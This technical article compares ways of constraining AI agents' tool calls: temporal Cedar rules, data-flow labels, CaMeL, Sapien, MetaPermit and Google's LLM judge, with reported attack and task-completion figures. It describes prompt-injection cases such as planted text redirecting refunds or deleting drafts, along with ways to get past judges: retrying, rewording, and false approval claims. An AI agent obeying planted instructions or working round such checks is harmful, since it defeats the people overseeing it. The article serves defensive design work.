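InfoQ (2026) warns that a policy that works for sequential calls can fail when an agent makes several at once. Suppose a rule forbids a second refund after one has completed. If the agent requests two refunds at the same time, both pass because neither has completed when the engine checks them. Counting requests instead of completed refunds would fix this, but a failed refund would then block its own retry.

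AWS acknowledges that evaluation can take longer as the event log grows. It also acknowledges that Cedar's formal analysis doesn't work on policy sets with temporal conditions, which is why it made Dogwood a separate language. A company can still analyse its ordinary Cedar rules on their own, including hard denials such as the payroll ban.

### Following the data

Information-flow rules attach a label to each piece of data, and the label stays with the data as it moves. A text made from several sources may go only to people allowed by every source's label, as with summaries in Liu's memory system.

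Suppose a label on contract-4471 says it may go only to finance, legal and the supplier that signed it. The assistant can email that supplier about the contract but can't send the prices to a rival. Labels can also mark text as untrusted, so that the assistant can't send a payment to an address found in a stranger's email.

A language model mixes everything it has read, so nobody can reliably tell which source influenced which sentence. The safe solution is to give each output the labels of everything in the model's context, but after opening one payroll file, the assistant could write to hardly anyone. CaMeL, a research system, avoids this by separating planning from reading. One model writes a program from the user's request, another extracts data from untrusted text, and the system tracks what each value in the program may be used for.

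Ma and colleagues, who built MetaPermit, tested CaMeL with two language models on simulated tasks. Fewer than 0.5% of attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 26% of the users' tasks with one model and 42% with the other. Without a defence, each model completed about 62%. Much of the loss with the model that completed 26% came from incomplete programs. Of the 5,581 cases in which both the attack and the user's task failed, 4,706 contained at most two tool calls. These figures are therefore better evidence about how hard it is to plan a whole task in advance than about labels.

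Tiffany and colleagues raise two other objections to information-flow systems. Somebody has to label the data sources by hand, and the systems approve any action that untrusted text hasn't influenced, even if the action is the agent's own mistake. Labels also don't prevent inference. Dana may be allowed to discuss each of forty contracts with a consultant, but together the contracts could reveal the most her company is willing to pay.

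### Sapien writes a policy for each task

Task-scoped policies narrow the assistant's delegated authority to what one request needs. Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst published in October 2026, has a language model write this policy before the agent starts. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in a contract can't influence it. If Dana asks the assistant to email the controller a summary of contract-4471, the policy could look like this in simplified form:

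```
fetch_document(id="contract-4471")@contract
  . send_email(to="controller@example.com",
               body=PREDICATE(is_summary))
```

The dot means "and then", and `@contract` stores the result of the fetch. `is_summary` is a small function that checks the email's text, here by asking a language model whether it summarises the stored contract. Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a set of states that mark progress through the task, and allows a call only if the policy permits it as a next step. It therefore blocks any email attempted before the fetch, and any email to the rival at any time.

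The stored results matter when the request leaves out a detail. If a user asks for a refund to "the person who sent me money last week", the agent has to read the transaction list to identify the recipient. Sapien can require the recipient and amount to match an entry in that list. For a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien leaves a gap in the policy, which the model fills after the agent fetches the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then influence the policy, but the user did agree to let the list determine the tasks.

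Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks, and on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer ones involving 32 applications. They didn't count how often attacks fooled the agent. They assumed that an attacker already controlled it and that every check by a language model during the task passed, then determined whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. For comparison, they used a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task:

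| | No policy | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks still possible | 100% | 13–17% | 5–7% |
| Toolathlon attacks still possible | 100% | 68% | 35% |
| Average time per AgentDojo task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover the four models. The Toolathlon figures come from the full set of tasks, which the researchers ran only with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

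Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than an agent without a policy, and its success rate on the full Toolathlon set was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On a smaller Toolathlon sample with all four models, it completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 for the unrestricted agent. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data, such as a policy that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed "London Luxury".

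Nearly all the delay comes from writing the policy, which took 148 seconds on average for a Toolathlon task and 43 to 100 seconds for an AgentDojo task. The fixed checks that enforce the policy took less than 1 ms per step, plus 15 to 45 ms on Toolathlon for interception and logging. On long tasks, the agent recovered some of the lost time because it took fewer steps with the policy's guidance. For a quick question like Dana's, waiting a minute before the assistant starts would be hard to accept.

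Most of the attacks that remained possible, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning. The attacker usually hid the harm in text the task required the agent to write. In one Toolathlon example, the agent had to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wanted it to change a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. Vague requests also weaken the policy. If Dana asks the assistant to "handle my inbox", almost any reply falls within the task.

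### MetaPermit turns judgement into fixed choices

MetaPermit, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, applies fixed rules to a language model's answers about each call. The model answers five questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
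- Does the user's request justify the arguments?

The rules deny a call if the user wants no action, the goal makes no sense, the tool is irrelevant or the request doesn't justify the arguments. Of the remaining calls, they allow those that are low-risk and those that are risky but required by a clear goal. They deny everything else, including risky calls when the goal is ambiguous or the tool is merely helpful. If Dana asks for an email to the controller, the rules should deny a call that addresses it to the rival, because her request doesn't justify that recipient.

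Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attack cases on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, an extension with more open-ended tasks:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with MetaPermit | User tasks completed under attack, without and with MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.5%, 0% | 62.4%, 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9%, 0.1% | 62.8%, 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0%, 1.5% | 45.6%, 31.9% |

In the six MiniMax cases that make up the 0.1%, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and no harmful call ran. Completion rates fell most on open-ended tasks. On GitHub tasks, Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 69% to 19%, perhaps because these tasks can require an agent to follow useful instructions from third parties. Ma and colleagues don't report the added delay. Each new call needs another answer from the model, so if each answer took two seconds, a 40-call task would take 80 seconds longer.

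These attack rates aren't comparable with Sapien's, because Ma and colleagues counted attacks that worked on particular models, while Tiffany and colleagues counted attacks that a fully controlled agent could carry out. MetaPermit's model reads the results of earlier tool calls, so under Sapien's assumptions an attacker could dictate all five answers and MetaPermit would block nothing.

In a separate test closer to that situation, Ma and colleagues gave MetaPermit 95 harmful calls, along with planted text that revealed the rules and told the model how to answer. MetaPermit allowed none of the calls, although the planted text changed the model's answer about risk in 17% of cases. The first two answers also changed, in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases, even though Ma and colleagues write that retrieved text can't affect them. The planted text may have affected them because the model gives all five answers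 together, but chance could also explain such small numbers.

### Google's judge at the gateway

Google's semantic governance policies, a preview feature in November 2026, leave the whole decision to a language model acting as a judge. According to Google Cloud's *Overview* of the feature, administrators write rules in plain English. When an agent's model proposes a tool call, Google's gateway sends the call, the rules and the conversation to the judge, which checks whether the call matches the user's request and obeys the rules. If either check fails, the call doesn't run and the agent receives a denial message.

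*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google example close to Dana's case. A finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never requested it. Dana's company could write a similar rule against sending contract terms to anyone except the supplier that signed the contract.

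The judge bases its decision on the information it receives, which may be false. In one scenario from Google Cloud, a rule requires a manager's approval before a marketing campaign starts. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge accepts this as proof. A fixed rule could instead check the approval system, where the user can't simply claim to have approval.

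Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends trying the rules in dry run mode, its version of observe mode, before enforcing them. The judge also doesn't evaluate model responses streamed piece by piece. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains how to inspect the delay and reasoning for each decision, but gives no typical delay or error rate. In its sample log entry, one verdict on a refund used 1,859 tokens.

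### Predictable rules or contextual judgement

Fixed rules are consistent, but they can be too coarse to separate legitimate requests from harmful ones. Ma and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. An attacker named Eve writes a transaction note instructing the agent to send the money to her instead. A rule about the payment tool treats both transfers alike unless someone lists every legitimate payee in advance.

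A judge can detect that Alice never mentioned Eve, but it may answer differently next time. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorisation questions 20 times each. A judge that answered "allow" or "deny" directly gave the same answer all 20 times on 16 questions, and MetaPermit did so on 21. The five-question difference is weak evidence that MetaPermit is better, and both results are poor for access control.

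In a separate comparison, MetaPermit also stopped more attacks and completed more tasks than the direct judge. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the fixed choices. However, only MetaPermit's prompt included an instruction to treat tool results as untrusted, which may explain some of the difference.

Inconsistency is especially risky with agents because they retry. Suppose a judge denies a harmful call 75% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of four attempts gets through is

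1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

Storing the denial and applying it to identical calls would help, although an agent can avoid a match by rewording its email. Wrong denials accumulate too. If a judge wrongly denies 2% of legitimate calls, a task with 40 such calls has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of at least one wrong denial.

The evidence supports both sides' objections. Most attacks that Sapien's fixed checks couldn't rule out depended on meaning, and the judges often changed their answers. Fixed rules make sense wherever the company can state the condition exactly. For example, one of Google's sample rules has the judge refuse automated refunds above $75, but ordinary code would compare the two numbers faster and more reliably.

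### Letting a judge deny but never override

A common compromise is to require approval from both. The fixed rules decide first which requests are permissible, and the judge can only remove some of them:

allowed requests = requests the fixed rules allow \ requests the judge denies

An attacker who completely fools the judge gains only what the fixed rules already allow. Sapien treats its model-based checks this way, and Google describes its judge as supplementing access control without overriding it.

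AWS builds the same arrangement into Cedar. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that the gateway can use scores from classifiers, which are models that check text for content such as violence, prompt attacks or personal data. A forbid rule can deny a request when the score exceeds a threshold. These classifiers detect kinds of content rather than a user's intent, so they might catch a bank account number in Dana's email but miss a contract price.

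In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested a classifier check with violent messages. The gateway blocked one Japanese threat in three of four attempts, probably because the message's score varied around the threshold. When a faulty rule left the gateway unable to evaluate the classifier check, the gateway denied every request to the affected service. This is safer than standard Cedar, which would skip the faulty forbid rule.

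Jinno added a rule that permits everything so that ordinary requests would get through. This is reasonable in a demonstration, but it leaves the classifier as the only barrier. The compromise limits the damage from a fooled judge only if the fixed rules are narrow, and a company may be tempted to loosen them once it has a judge. Even narrow rules leave a gap in Dana's case. If finance must be able to write to every supplier and the company has no flow labels, only the judge prevents the assistant from sending one supplier's prices to another.

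MetaPermit on its own doesn't fit the compromise, because it can allow a call based on the model's answers. Putting fixed permissions in front of it would solve that.

A judge that can only deny can still do damage by blocking legitimate work. An attacker who can't steal a contract might plant text that makes every email about it look suspicious to the judge. Dana then needs someone who can review the denial and send the message without the assistant. If the agent could override the judge, the attacker could use the same planted text to trigger the override.
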